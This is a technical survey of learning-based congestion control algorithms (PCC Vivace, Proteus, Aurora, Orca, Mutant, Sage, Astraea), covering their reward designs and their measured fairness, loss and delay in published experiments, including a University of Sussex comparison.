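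The step rules better explain why Vivace flows reach equal rates. When the link has room, the utility slope is 0.57 for the sender at 90 Mbps and 0.71 for the sender at 10 Mbps, so both increase their rates by similar amounts. When the queue grows, the cap on step size makes both cut their rates by about the same percentage. This is close to the additive increase and multiplicative decrease that Chiu and Jain showed to be fair.

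In the original tests, four Vivace flows shared a 100 Mbps link fairly and with less fluctuation than four BBR or Cubic flows. When a second flow joined, Vivace settled near equal shares in almost 60% less time than Allegro and was about as stable afterwards. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) also reports high fairness between Vivace flows with equal base RTTs. However, *Evaluating Learning Congestion control Schemes for LEO Constellations* (2025), a study of low-orbit satellite networks, reports that Vivace becomes very unfair when the base RTTs differ.

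### The price of tolerating random loss

A sender that ignores some loss because it might be random will also ignore some loss that it causes itself. Vivace's utility function makes it possible to calculate how much. In the simplest case, t = 1 and b = 0, so only loss matters, and c = 1/p, so each sender tolerates a random loss rate of p.

At equilibrium, sending slightly more brings a sender no benefit. Of each extra packet's worth of data, the link drops a fraction L. The extra data also raises the loss rate on everything else the sender has on the link. This second cost is (1 − L)/n when n equal senders share the link. The senders stop speeding up when the two costs add up to p:

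L + (1 − L)/n = p, so L = (pn − 1)/(n − 1)

With p = 0.05, up to 20 senders have no loss at equilibrium. With 100 senders the loss rate is (5 − 1)/99, or about 4%, and with 1,000 it is 4.9%. As the number of senders grows, the loss they cause approaches 5%, the random loss rate they were designed to tolerate.

Dong and colleagues tested this with up to about 40 flows, adding 8 Mbps of capacity and 25 KB of buffer for each. The loss-only version of Vivace levelled off at about 5% loss. Allegro, which also tolerates about 5% random loss, reached 9% because its rate control overshoots more. BBR kept nearly full throughput with up to 15% random loss, and its flows lost 14% of their packets when many of them competed. The theorem doesn't cover BBR, so the closeness of these two figures suggests, but doesn't prove, that the trade-off is general. The test used the BBR in a 2017 Linux kernel, well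 before BBRv3 and its 2% loss limit.

Default Vivace should have avoided the problem, since the delay penalty is meant to stop senders before the buffer overflows. But default Vivace's loss rate was low only with one flow and rose as more flows joined. Dong and colleagues suggest that measurement noise and the senders' constant trials, which the model leaves out, caused the increase.

Random loss also reduces throughput sharply at a lower loss rate than the formula predicts. On a 100 Mbps link, both versions of Vivace kept more than 90 Mbps with up to 3% random loss and more than 80 Mbps with up to 3.5%. Beyond that, their throughput dropped towards 10 Mbps. Random losses come in bursts, so when loss averages 4%, it exceeds 5% in some intervals, and the sender cuts its rate after those.

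### Sharing a link with Cubic

A controller that reacts to delay usually does badly when it shares a link with Cubic, because Cubic's queue raises the RTT and the controller backs off. FAST TCP, an older design that compares the current RTT with the lowest it has measured, has this problem.

Vivace's use of the RTT's slope is supposed to stop Cubic flows from crowding it out. Dong and colleagues sum up the aim as "care about latency when your rate selection makes a difference". If many Cubic flows keep the buffer full, the RTT is high but steady. A faster trial can't lengthen a full queue, so the router drops the extra packets and the RTT's slope is about zero in both trials. The comparison then depends only on throughput and loss, and Vivace competes as a loss-based controller.

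The formula achieves this only when the buffer is nearly always full. With one or two Cubic flows, the queue shrinks after each loss and then grows again. Vivace's penalty multiplies the RTT's slope by Vivace's own rate, whichever flow causes the slope. Suppose a Cubic flow alone makes the RTT rise by 0.02 seconds per second. Each Mbps that Vivace sends then lowers its utility by 900 × 0.02 = 18 points and adds only about 0.6, so Vivace slows down even though its own rate did not affect the RTT.

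The friendliness experiment shows both effects. Dong and colleagues ran one flow of each new controller against a growing number of Cubic flows, up to 32, on a bottleneck with a 30-millisecond RTT. For each flow, they added 4 Mbps of capacity and 30 KB of buffer (two BDPs) in one series, and 8 Mbps and 5 KB (about a sixth of a BDP) in another. They divided the new flow's throughput by the average Cubic flow's.

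Default Vivace got less throughput than a Cubic flow when it competed with few Cubic flows, and came closest of all the new controllers to an equal share when it competed with many. The loss-only version was aggressive. Its ratio levelled off at about 2.5 with the small buffer, compared with 8 for Allegro, and at about 5 with the large one. BBR did worst. It was reasonably friendly to a single Cubic flow with the large buffer, as its designers had reported, but its ratio rose in proportion to the number of Cubic flows until there were about 16, as if all the Cubic flows together were one competitor.

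On this evidence, default Vivace is much friendlier than Allegro, but it gives up some of its own share of bandwidth when it competes with only a few Cubic flows. In Mazilu and colleagues' retest, Vivace also got much less bandwidth than Cubic. Dong and colleagues accepted that only large-scale deployment could show whether Vivace would take too little bandwidth on the Internet. They were somewhat reassured by tests between three home WiFi networks and 14 Amazon data centres, where default Vivace's median throughput was 3.7 times Cubic's and 11.6% above BBR's.

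### Gains on wired links, trouble on wireless ones

The clearest improvement over Allegro is in delay. On an emulated 100 Mbps link with a 30-millisecond RTT, default Vivace kept 95th-percentile queueing delay to at most 2 milliseconds, whatever the buffer size. The loss-only version filled the buffer, as Allegro does. Vivace also needed only 7.5 KB of buffer to reach 90 Mbps, 95% less than Cubic needed.

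Dong and colleagues repeated Allegro's test on a rapidly changing link. The loss-only version of Vivace achieved 5.4% more throughput than default Allegro. The 72.5% gain over Allegro reported in the paper's introduction is, according to the detailed results, a comparison of loss-only Vivace with Allegro's delay-sensitive variant. Default Vivace was about as fast as default Allegro but lost less than half as many packets (3.3% at the median), because it slowed down sooner when capacity dropped.

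Vivace performed worst on a recorded trace of Verizon's LTE mobile network, where the capacity changes within milliseconds and the queues are very deep. The sender's measurements are noisy if the monitor interval is short and out of date if it is long. Default Vivace had the lowest throughput of the controllers tested, because it treated ordinary variations in delay as signs of a growing queue. Compared with BBR, the loss-only version had half the delay and 16% less throughput. Sprout, a controller built around a model of mobile links, had 75% less delay than the loss-only version but 36% less throughput.

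Reducing b from 900 to 2 helped. This version had 39% less delay than Vegas, a conventional delay-based TCP, but also 26% less throughput. By the formula above, b = 2 prevents a queue on a 10 Mbps link only when there are at most two senders. Dong and colleagues considered this acceptable on LTE, where the network schedules each user's traffic separately and few flows compete. The best value of b therefore depends on the type of network, which a sender often doesn't know.

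Later tests found the same weakness on ordinary WiFi. Meng, Rozen Schiff and colleagues (2020), in *PCC Proteus*, sent data from two flats and two restaurants to 16 Amazon cloud regions. Vivace and Copa, another delay-sensitive controller, had the lowest throughput of the controllers designed for normal traffic, and Cubic had the highest. The 2018 home tests had found the reverse order, although several of the same researchers ran both studies. The RTT on these WiFi links typically varied by up to 5 milliseconds, with occasional spikes of tens of milliseconds. For its WiFi tests, the 2018 team had raised the threshold for ignoring slopes from 0.01 to 0.05, so Vivace's results there already depended on adjusting the threshold to the noise. In extreme cases, delay jitter can starve a Vivace flow. Compira Labs later had to change the algorithm for production use.

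### Other goals with the same algorithm

Because the utility function is separate from the rate control, designers can change what a sender wants without changing how it searches. Dong and colleagues showed this with a version that gives each flow a chosen share of a link. The utility of flow i is

uᵢ = xᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ · (1/(1 − L) − 1)

To give flow i the rate xᵢ* on a link of capacity C, an operator sets the constant cᵢ to C/xᵢ*. For a 75/25 split of 100 Mbps, the two constants are 1.33 and 4. In a test with two flows, the constants changed three times and the rates closely followed the targets. This method works only if one organisation controls every sender on the link.

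Gilad and colleagues extended the utility function to connections that use several paths at once, such as a phone's WiFi and mobile links. They first tried adjusting all the paths' rates together, but this made every path wait for the one with the longest RTT. In their final design, each path has its own utility function and timing, and the only information it needs about the other paths is their sending rates. In Internet tests, files downloaded about 1.6 times as fast as with MPTCP, the conventional multipath version of TCP.

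PCC Proteus, by Meng and colleagues, is for traffic that can wait, such as software updates and backups. A controller that yields to everything else is called a scavenger. The best-known scavenger, LEDBAT, aims to add at most 100 milliseconds of queueing delay. If the buffer holds less than 100 milliseconds of data, LEDBAT never reaches that target and competes with Cubic on equal terms. It also takes bandwidth from controllers that keep queues short, because they back off long before it does.

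Proteus has three utility functions. The one for normal traffic, Proteus-P, is the same as Vivace's except that it ignores falling RTTs. In Vivace, a falling RTT turns the delay penalty into a reward. In the worked example above, the sender's second cut would be 15%, to 89 Mbps, which is already low enough to drain the queue. But while the queue lasts, an even lower rate drains it faster and scores higher, so the sender keeps slowing down. Proteus-P removes this reward because Meng and colleagues found that it took senders well below capacity and delayed convergence.

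The scavenger function, Proteus-S, subtracts one more penalty:

u_S = u_P − d · x · σ(RTT), with d = 1,500

Here σ(RTT) is the standard deviation, in seconds, of the RTTs within one interval. Other flows make the queue rise and fall as they probe for bandwidth. These changes can cancel out in the slope but still raise the standard deviation. At 50 Mbps, a deviation of more than about 0.4 milliseconds makes the scavenger slow down. To compare the two signals, Meng and colleagues sent a steady 20 Mbps stream over a 100 Mbps link, with and without short Cubic flows arriving nine times a second. They picked random pairs of readings, one from each condition. The standard deviation indicated the wrong condition in 0.6% of pairs, and the slope in 8%.

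Proteus-S yielded well in most tests. On a 50 Mbps link with a buffer of either 0.4 or 2 BDPs, a Cubic flow beside Proteus-S kept at least 98% of the throughput it had alone, and a BBR flow kept at least 95%. With the larger buffer, BBR kept 26% beside LEDBAT. On the WiFi links, the median Cubic flow kept about 91% beside Proteus-S and 76% beside LEDBAT. But Cubic kept at least 90% beside Proteus-S in only about half of the cases, so even this scavenger often noticeably slows other flows on real networks.

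The third function, Proteus-H, uses u_P below a threshold rate and u_S above it. If two such flows share a 70 Mbps link and have thresholds of 15 and 60 Mbps, the first should stop competing at 15 and leave 55 for the second, whereas equal shares would be 35 each. Meng and colleagues used this for video, setting the threshold from each video's maximum bit rate and the space left in its playback buffer. When one 4K video and three ordinary high-definition ones shared 110 Mbps, the 4K video spent 68% less time stalled than when all four used Proteus-P.

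A sensitive scavenger also reacts to noise, so Proteus discards RTTs from suspiciously bunched acknowledgements, ignores slopes smaller than the error of the fitted line, and decides by majority over three pairs of trials. These rules have no theoretical guarantee. Meng and colleagues argue that a mix of normal and scavenger senders has exactly one equilibrium, but they don't prove that the scavengers get the smaller share in it. Their argument has the same gap as Vivace's, since unequal splits that exactly fill the link can be stable when the queue is empty.

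Yielding is also voluntary. Meng and colleagues expect companies to yield when it benefits them, such as when a phone maker's updates would otherwise slow down other apps on the same phone.

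## Aurora and Orca: policies trained by reinforcement learning

On each connection, a PCC sender has to learn from scratch, by experimenting on the user's own traffic, that sending too fast causes queues and then packet loss. Reinforcement learning moves these experiments into a simulator, where a policy can make more than a million decisions, many of them bad, without slowing anyone's traffic.

### How Aurora works

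In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy, which maps states to actions, to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Jay and colleagues apply this to PCC in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. The agent is the sender, each step is one monitor interval, and each action is a change of sending rate.

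After every interval, Aurora computes three statistics. The latency gradient is the slope of latency over time, as in Vivace. The latency ratio is the interval's mean latency divided by the lowest mean of any interval so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. None of them depends on the absolute speed or length of the path, so a slow link and a fast one can produce the same readings. The policy receives the last ten sets of statistics, or 30 numbers. In training, a history of two intervals eventually did about as well as ten, but a single interval did not, probably because one reading can't show whether loss rises with the sending rate.

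The policy's output, a, changes the rate x as follows:

x_new = x · (1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0
x_new = x / (1 − 0.025a) if a < 0

*Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a course project that rebuilt and retrained Aurora, gives the range of a as −1 to 1. A sender at 100 Mbps can therefore move only to a rate between 97.6 and 102.5 Mbps in one step. The neural network that computes a has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, with about 1,500 adjustable parameters in all. This is tiny by current standards, but linear models did much worse.

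The reward is

10 · throughput − 1000 · latency − 2000 · loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. On a link of 500 packets per second, filling the link earns 5,000 points, while 100 milliseconds of queueing costs 100 and 1% loss costs 20. Throughput therefore dominates until the link is full, and after that only the penalties can change. Vivace's utility function has a curved term for throughput because its convergence proof needs one. Jay and colleagues attempted no such proof and could use a straight line.

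The discount factor γ matters because a queue takes time to fill, so the penalty for sending too fast may arrive several intervals after the decision. With γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward, training produced no useful policy. With γ = 0.5 it eventually produced a reasonable one, and with γ = 0.99 it did so much faster.

### Inside and outside the training ranges

Aurora's simulator is a few hundred lines of Python. It models a link as a queue, choosing the bandwidth, latency, queue size and random loss rate at random for each run and then holding them fixed. Each run has only one sender, which starts at between 30% and 150% of the link's bandwidth. Retraining took Mbrice and Liu about 20 minutes on one machine.

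Jay and colleagues then tested the policy on emulated links that carried real packets, and changed one property at a time:

| Property | Training range | Test range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 1.2–6 Mbps | 1–128 Mbps | Nearly full use of the link throughout, with latency close to Vivace's and far below Cubic's |
| Latency | 50–500 ms | 1–512 ms | Poor at 1 ms |
| Queue size | 2–2,981 packets | 1–10,000 packets | Throughput similar to Vivace's and well above Cubic's |
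| Random loss | 0–5% | 0–8% | Near-capacity throughput at higher loss rates than Cubic or Vivace |

This result is better than the training ranges would suggest, since even the standard test link, with 30 Mbps and 30 milliseconds of latency, lay outside them. The choice of inputs probably explains much of it, because the policy receives only ratios and slopes, which do not directly distinguish 6 Mbps from 128 Mbps. The failure at 1 millisecond fits this explanation. Packet processing in the emulator added about a millisecond of noise that the simulator lacked, which is enough to double the latency ratio on such a short path.

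Aurora's latency advantage over Cubic is less impressive, because Cubic fills any available queue and the standard test link had a queue of 1,000 packets, which takes 400 milliseconds to drain at 30 Mbps. Aurora faced stronger competitors on a link whose capacity changed every five seconds to a random value between 16 and 32 Mbps. It nearly matched BBR's throughput with much lower latency and beat Vivace on both measures. Compared with Copa, a hand-designed controller that reacts to delay, it had 4.2% more throughput and 16% more latency.

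All of these tests used a single flow.

### Aurora beside other flows

Aurora never shared a link in training. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, a 2024 study that retrained more than 100 Aurora agents, reports that the starting rates used in training led mostly to low congestion. Jay and colleagues warned that Aurora had a significant probability of behaving unfairly in some scenarios and might be unfriendly to TCP. The obvious remedy is to train the policy beside TCP, but they cautioned that it might then learn to cause occasional packet loss, because loss makes TCP back off and frees capacity.

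Aurora's reward would encourage something like this on fast links. Suppose two equal senders exactly fill a link whose buffer is already full, and one of them adds a packet per second. Under the loss model in Dong's thesis, that sender gains half a packet per second of throughput, which adds 5 points to its reward. The extra loss subtracts 20 points on the slowest training link, which carries 100 packets per second, but only 0.24 on a 100 Mbps link, which carries about 8,300. Vivace avoids this problem by multiplying its loss penalty by the sending rate.

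Aurora has mostly performed poorly when flows compete, though the test set-ups differ a good deal. Mazilu and colleagues left Aurora out of their comparison to keep their plots legible, but report that it had done poorly in earlier tests, particularly when several flows competed. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) describes training two Aurora flows together in a simulated data centre, where they never settled at stable rates. It suggests that this was because each agent sees only part of the network and the other agent keeps changing its behaviour.

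In Mbrice and Liu's simulator, a retrained Aurora flow averaged 3.03 Mbps while a competing Cubic flow averaged 0.32 Mbps, a ratio of 9.5. The harm to Cubic, meaning the share of its solo throughput that it lost, averaged only 24%, so Cubic was probably slow on many of these links even when alone. Raising the loss penalty in the reward from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the ratio to 5.2 and the harm to 12%. An explicit penalty for exceeding a fair share, which Mbrice and Liu had tuned against another Aurora flow, raised the ratio to 13.

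Two Aurora flows shared a link fairly evenly in the same simulator, with a mean Jain's index of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.67. Mbrice and Liu contrast this with an index below 0.5, which they attribute to Astraea's designers (Astraea is a later controller). An index below 0.5 is impossible for two flows, because it is 0.5 even when one flow takes all the bandwidth. Mbrice and Liu suggest that random loss of up to 5% in training made their policy reduce its sending rate quickly, but the original Aurora was trained on the same range. It remains unclear whether Aurora flows share fairly with each other.

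### A frozen policy compared with live experiment

PCC Allegro needs four trials for each decision and Vivace needs two, and half of those trials use a rate that turns out to be worse. Aurora adjusts its rate after every interval without testing rates just to compare them. It also uses a history of ten intervals, whereas Vivace compares the scores of two.

Aurora makes decisions more often than Vivace but can still respond more slowly. With steps of at most 2.5%, Aurora needs 29 intervals to go from 50 to 100 Mbps. Vivace needs about ten decisions, or at least 20 intervals, because its steps grow. Aurora's advantage must therefore come from choosing the right direction more often, if its training prepared it for the situation.

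That preparation helped on the link that alternates between 20 and 40 Mbps. In Mbrice and Liu's reproduction, Aurora averaged 26.3 Mbps over 25 seconds, or 94% of the capacity, while Cubic averaged 18.4 Mbps. Aurora also did much better than Vivace's no-regret guarantee, which is only to match the best fixed rate. That rate is 20 Mbps if such a link has almost no buffer.

Aurora is not guaranteed to do even as well as the best fixed rate on a new path. When a PCC sender chooses a bad rate, its next trials usually show that a different rate scores better. Aurora computes its reward only during training, so if its frozen policy responds badly to a pattern of readings, it will respond the same way each time that pattern recurs. Jay and colleagues say that PCC is robust but does not adapt to the regularities of a particular network, and that guarantees outside the training conditions would be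 valuable for Aurora's adoption. They suggest detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back on a conventional controller.

### Orca: a policy on top of Cubic

Orca, which Abbasloo, Yen and Chao introduced in *Classic Meets Modern* in 2020, runs a conventional controller all the time instead of keeping one in reserve. Cubic adjusts the congestion window on each acknowledgement, and at regular intervals a policy corrects the result. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, a method of training controllers with formal proofs, give the correction as

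window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window, with a between −1 and 1

Orca's policy takes as inputs the throughput, loss rate, queueing delay, smoothed RTT, number of acknowledgements and time since the last report. Its output, a, ranges from −1 to 1 and scales the congestion window that Cubic proposes. The window is unchanged at a = 0, doubled at a = 0.5, quadrupled at a = 1 and cut to a quarter at a = −1. If Cubic proposes 250 packets, the BDP of a 100 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT, the policy can set the window anywhere from about 62 to 1,000 packets.

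This range limits a single correction. It would also be a loose safety bound if Cubic kept a separate window and the policy always multiplied that. But if Cubic continues from the window that the policy has just set, successive factors compound. Leaving aside Cubic's own adjustments, four maximum increases would then take a window of 10 packets to 2,560, ten times the BDP of this path, and four maximum cuts would take 250 packets to less than one. Cubic would counteract the increases only weakly. It multiplies its window by 0.7 when it detects loss, normally no more than once per round trip, and it takes four such cuts to cancel one quadrupling.

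Even a strict limit of four times would permit a lot of harm. Flows that share a queue get bandwidth roughly in proportion to their windows. If a policy held its window at four times a Cubic competitor's on a 100 Mbps link, it would take 80 Mbps and leave the competitor 20, a harm of 60%.

The lower limit does not protect against repeated errors by the policy. In one of Yang and colleagues' traces, delay was low and Cubic correctly raised the window above 100 packets, but the policy kept cutting it below 50, leaving the link underused for a long time. They attribute this to states that were absent from Orca's training. Small measurement errors can trigger similar failures. The policy can also set the window too high, which causes packet loss. *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control* (Giacomoni, 2023) reports that with small buffers Orca retransmitted up to a thousand times as many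 packets as Cubic.

### Why Orca was supposed to be fair

Orca's training reward uses a measure called power, which is throughput divided by delay:

reward = [(T − ζ · L) / D] ÷ [T_max / D_min]

T is throughput, L is the loss rate, D is delay, and ζ sets the weight of loss. T_max and D_min are the highest throughput and lowest delay observed. The formula treats D as equal to D_min until D exceeds D_min by a chosen factor, so it doesn't penalize a short queue.

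On the same 100 Mbps path, with D as the RTT and no loss, a window of half the BDP gives a reward of 0.5, and a window of one BDP gives 1. A window of two BDPs doubles the RTT without increasing throughput, so the reward drops back to 0.5 (provided that the tolerance for short queues is less than a factor of two). A single sender therefore gets the highest reward at Chiu and Jain's knee.

According to Mazilu and colleagues, Orca's designers argued that flows would share fairly because the reward includes power and because the underlying Cubic contributes additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Neither reason is convincing. Power measures a sender's throughput against the highest it has observed, and no term in the reward accounts for other flows' shares. A latecomer that has never had more than 20 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link therefore earns the full reward for 20 Mbps with low delay.

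The second half fails because the policy changes the rule that made Cubic's adjustments fair. Chiu and Jain's argument requires senders to add similar amounts when they increase their windows. If two flows have windows in a ratio of 70 to 30 and both policies double them, the ratio stays the same. If only the larger flow's policy does so, the ratio becomes 140 to 30. Cubic's adjustments between corrections may bring the windows closer in size again, but whether they have time depends on the policies. In the Sussex measurements, Orca was extremely unfair in many settings, both to other Orca flows and to Cubic.

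The original evaluation could easily have missed this. Yang and colleagues count Orca among the learned controllers that frequently outperform hand-written ones in typical networks. Mazilu and colleagues don't dispute that it can fill an empty link, but they complain that the tests showed little else. Many tests sent one flow over one path, where the window soon reaches a value the policy favours and then barely changes. The designers tried several BDPs when they measured queueing but only one when they measured friendliness to TCP. In the Internet tests, a single flow crossed paths within and between continents, and it is unclear whether it met any congestion. The fairness tests used randomly selected paths whose characteristics the designers did not discuss, so nobody can repeat them.

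### Mutant and ORC

Later hybrids restrict the learned part more, or at least differently. *Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) lets it choose only which existing algorithm controls the window. The prototype supports 11 algorithms from the Linux kernel, including Cubic, Vegas and BBRv2, and a selection procedure narrows these to six before a connection starts. Mutant then picks one of the six every 10 milliseconds. The chosen algorithm resumes from its own saved state but takes over the current window from its predecessor.

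The choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines: the learner sees the payoff only of the option it picks. Mutant compresses 55 network statistics into 16 numbers and predicts from them what each algorithm would earn, with a reward again based on power. It then picks the algorithm with the highest value of

predicted reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t counts the decisions so far and n is how often Mutant has picked that algorithm. After one second, or 100 decisions, an algorithm with 50 picks gets a bonus of 0.43 and one with five picks gets 1.36. The bonus makes Mutant try neglected algorithms occasionally, and it shrinks as experience accumulates.

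With a pool of six algorithms, Mutant ranked in the top 10% of controllers about 71% of the time. Larger pools lowered that figure because Mutant spent more time exploring. A deliberately varied pool also did worse than one the selection procedure had chosen for the specific network.

Pappone and colleagues tested Mutant on recorded LTE and 5G traces and on emulated wired links, where it was consistently among the best. They also ran ten 30-second flows for each controller between real hosts within and between the United States and Europe. Mutant's delay was 3.85% below that of the second version of BBR and 3.60% below the average of four trained controllers, including Orca, while its throughput stayed high. These margins are small, and Mutant also benefited from more advance preparation than the word "online" suggests. The team ran the selection procedure on each network before measuring,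 and the encoder that compresses the statistics was already trained. The emulated wired links all had buffers of at least one BDP, so the tests on them left out the small buffers where Orca causes the most loss.

To measure harm, the team ran Mutant beside one other flow on an emulated cellular link. The competitors were Cubic, BBR, Vegas, Hybla (another conventional algorithm), and a second Mutant flow. They lost between 9% and 31% of the throughput they had alone. If each flow could fill the link by itself, equal sharing would reduce its throughput by 50%, so these losses are low, but the team's description of them as "negligible" understates a 31% loss. The test was also narrow, since it covered only one link and one competitor at a time.

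The safety of individual algorithms does not carry over to a policy that switches among them, even though such a policy looks safer than one that sets the window freely. Cubic's long record comes from connections that use Cubic throughout, including its window reduction after a loss. A connection that switches algorithms every 10 milliseconds can let one algorithm enlarge the window, then switch to another before the first would have reduced it. Mutant sometimes outperformed every algorithm in its pool, so its overall behaviour differed from that of each of them.

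ORC, which Li and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps learning during the connection and uses BBR to restrain its experiments. Mazilu and colleagues describe the aim as preventing exploratory decisions that would make performance worse than BBR's. This addresses a weakness of learning online, which is that each bad trial degrades the user's connection. Orca's fixed range of factors doesn't check results in this way. Li and colleagues built ORC on Pantheon, a shared platform for testing congestion control, but have not published its code, so other researchers can't easily measure how well the restraint works. A comparison with BBR's performance also protects mainly the sender. BBR took several times an average Cubic flow's share in the Vivace tests, so a controller could match it without being friendly to Cubic.

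## Six controllers on shared links: the University of Sussex experiment

Most fairness results for learned controllers come from the teams that designed them, and each team chose its own links, buffers and competitors. In October 2025, Mazilu and colleagues at the University of Sussex compared six controllers under the same conditions. Cubic and BBRv3 use hand-designed rules, Vivace uses live experiments, and Orca adds a trained policy to Cubic. Sage and Astraea are newer trained policies whose training included competing traffic, unlike Aurora's.

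### Sage: a policy learned from recordings

In *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) trained Sage without having it send any packets. They first ran 13 algorithms from the Linux kernel, including Cubic, Vegas and the second version of BBR, on more than 1,000 emulated networks, and recorded over 60 million data points. Each data point contains 69 measurements of the connection, the factor by which the algorithm changed its congestion window, and a reward.

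In some recordings the algorithm had the link to itself, and the reward was a form of power, as in Orca. In others it shared the link with a Cubic flow, and the reward was

exp(−8(x − 1)²)

where x is the algorithm's throughput divided by its fair share. On a 100 Mbps link with one Cubic flow, 50 Mbps earns 1, 40 or 60 Mbps earns 0.73, and 25 or 75 Mbps earns 0.14. Yielding too much costs as much as taking too much.

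Simply imitating the recordings worked badly. The 13 algorithms often do contradictory things in the same situation, and an imitator's mistakes soon lead it into situations that no recording contains. Sage's training therefore uses a second neural network, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The policy still imitates recorded actions, but it gives more weight to those that the second network rates above the policy's average choice. An action rated 1 point above that average gets a weight of 2.7, and one rated 1 point below gets 0.37.

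Yen and colleagues counted how often each machine-learned controller came within 10% of the best score. Sage did so in about 40% of the single-flow scenarios and 40% of those with Cubic. Another version had the same inputs and rewards but learned by trial and error on live emulated links. It came within 10% in 50% of the scenarios with Cubic but only 4% of the single-flow ones. Sage had learned from recordings made in these same scenarios, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar networks. On Internet paths between continents, Sage had 1.4 times Orca's throughput with similar delay, but Yen and colleagues still called it an open question how general its policy is.

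Sage's developers did not train it to share bandwidth with other Sage flows. They expected it to share fairly anyway, because a policy that can compete with Cubic should find it easier to share with flows running the same policy. A small test on a path to one remote server supported this.

### Astraea: fairness in the reward

Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, trained Astraea on links that carried two to five flows at once, all using the same policy. The reward covers the whole link:

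reward = c₀ · throughput − c₁ · latency − c₂ · loss − c₃ · unfairness − c₄ · instability

Unfairness is the standard deviation of the flows' recent average throughputs, divided by their total. For two flows, it is 0.1 when they get 60 and 40 Mbps, and 0.05 when they get 55 and 45 Mbps. Jain's index would give the policy a weaker incentive to close the last of the gap. Halving the gap in this example raises the index from 0.96 to 0.99, which cuts its distance from a perfect score of 1 to about a quarter.

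A sender on a real network can't measure the other flows' throughputs, so it can't compute this reward. During training, a second neural network, the critic, estimates future rewards from the state of the whole link, while the policy receives only its own flow's measurements. The deployed sender runs only the policy.

Astraea changes its window by Aurora's formula, at fixed intervals that don't depend on the RTT. Its inputs include two absolute values that Aurora lacks, the highest throughput and the lowest latency the flow has measured. When Liao and colleagues examined the trained policy, they found that a flow with little bandwidth tolerates more queueing delay than a flow with a lot. Flows that share a queue see the same delay, so there is a range of delays at which the small flow speeds up while the large one slows down. (One passage in their paper describes the relation the other way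 round, but that would drive the shares apart.)

The training links had 40 to 160 Mbps of bandwidth, base RTTs of 10 to 140 milliseconds, and buffers of 0.1 to 16 BDPs. In the designers' own test, three flows on a 100 Mbps link with a 30-millisecond RTT had an average Jain's index of 0.991. Flows took 0.4 seconds to come within 10% of their fair share after another flow joined or left, compared with 1.5 seconds for Orca and 3.4 for Vivace. The index stayed above 0.95 on links of 20 to 200 Mbps with RTTs of 30 to 200 milliseconds, a wider range than in training.

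### The experiment

Mazilu and colleagues ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours on an emulated network inside one 24-core machine. They used buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 BDPs, or 50, 250 and 1,000 packets on a 100 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT. They repeated each setting five times, using the trained models the designers had released. Aurora, which the Sussex team left out, had failed to share an 80 Mbps link at all in Liao and colleagues' tests.

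In the basic test, one flow runs for 2,000 RTTs and a second joins a quarter of the way through. The test measures the ratio of the two flows' goodput over the last 500 RTTs. The bottleneck capacity is 100 Mbps, and base RTTs range from 20 to 200 milliseconds. The table summarises the main results.

| Controller | Two like flows, equal RTTs | Two like flows, unequal RTTs | Beside Cubic, 0.2 BDP buffer | Beside Cubic, 4 BDP buffer | Changing bandwidth and RTT |
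|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Unfair, worst at 1 BDP | Very unfair at 1 and 4 BDP | Takes nearly everything | Mostly yields | Poor |
| Sage | Fair, but erratic at 0.2 BDP | Less fair than Cubic above 100 ms | Erratic, often takes more | Yields nearly everything | Worst |
| Astraea | Fair up to 140 ms | Fairest of the six | Near equal with one Cubic flow, at least 10 times the average with many | Yields, sometimes everything | Under half the optimum |
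| Vivace | Fair, but no more than Cubic | Shorter RTT dominates | Yields | Yields | Much worse than Cubic |
| Cubic | Fair, less so at 4 BDP | Unfair, especially at 0.2 BDP | – | – | Best |
| BBRv3 | Fair, except at 4 BDP | At 1 BDP, longer RTT starves shorter | Dominates | Near equal with one Cubic flow at long RTTs, dominates many | Close to Cubic |

### Flows of the same kind

With equal RTTs and a buffer of one BDP, one Orca flow always got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. Orca was fairer with the smallest buffer, though still less fair than Cubic, and with the largest buffer it was fairer than Cubic at some RTTs. Sage was fair at most settings but slow to reach equal shares. At an RTT of 80 milliseconds and a one-BDP buffer, its two flows took 110 seconds to do so. Mazilu and colleagues think Sage's results varied so much with the smallest buffer because its training had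 not included buffers that small.

Astraea's two flows had nearly equal windows. At 80 milliseconds, the windows differed by about 50 packets, while a half share of the BDP was about 330 packets. Fairness began to decline at 160 milliseconds, just beyond the training range.

Cubic and BBRv3 also had trouble with the four-BDP buffer. A large buffer overflows less often, so Cubic flows get fewer chances to converge. Individual BBRv3 runs showed that the timing of the second flow matters. If it starts just after the first flow has briefly cut its data in flight to measure the base RTT, it can't capture much bandwidth and leaves its start-up phase too early. It then records a low maximum bandwidth and so underestimates the BDP. Slight timing noise in the emulator determined whether this happened.

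In the tests with unequal RTTs, one flow had a base RTT of 20 milliseconds and the other up to 200. Astraea came close to equal shares at every buffer size, even when the second flow's RTT was outside its training range. Mazilu and colleagues credit its fixed control interval and a fairness term that ignores RTT. Vivace has neither, and its monitor interval is one RTT, so a flow with a 20-millisecond RTT can adjust its rate ten times while a flow with a 200-millisecond RTT adjusts once. Vivace's shorter-RTT flow dominated in every test, and Mazilu and colleagues consider this difference in timing the likely cause.

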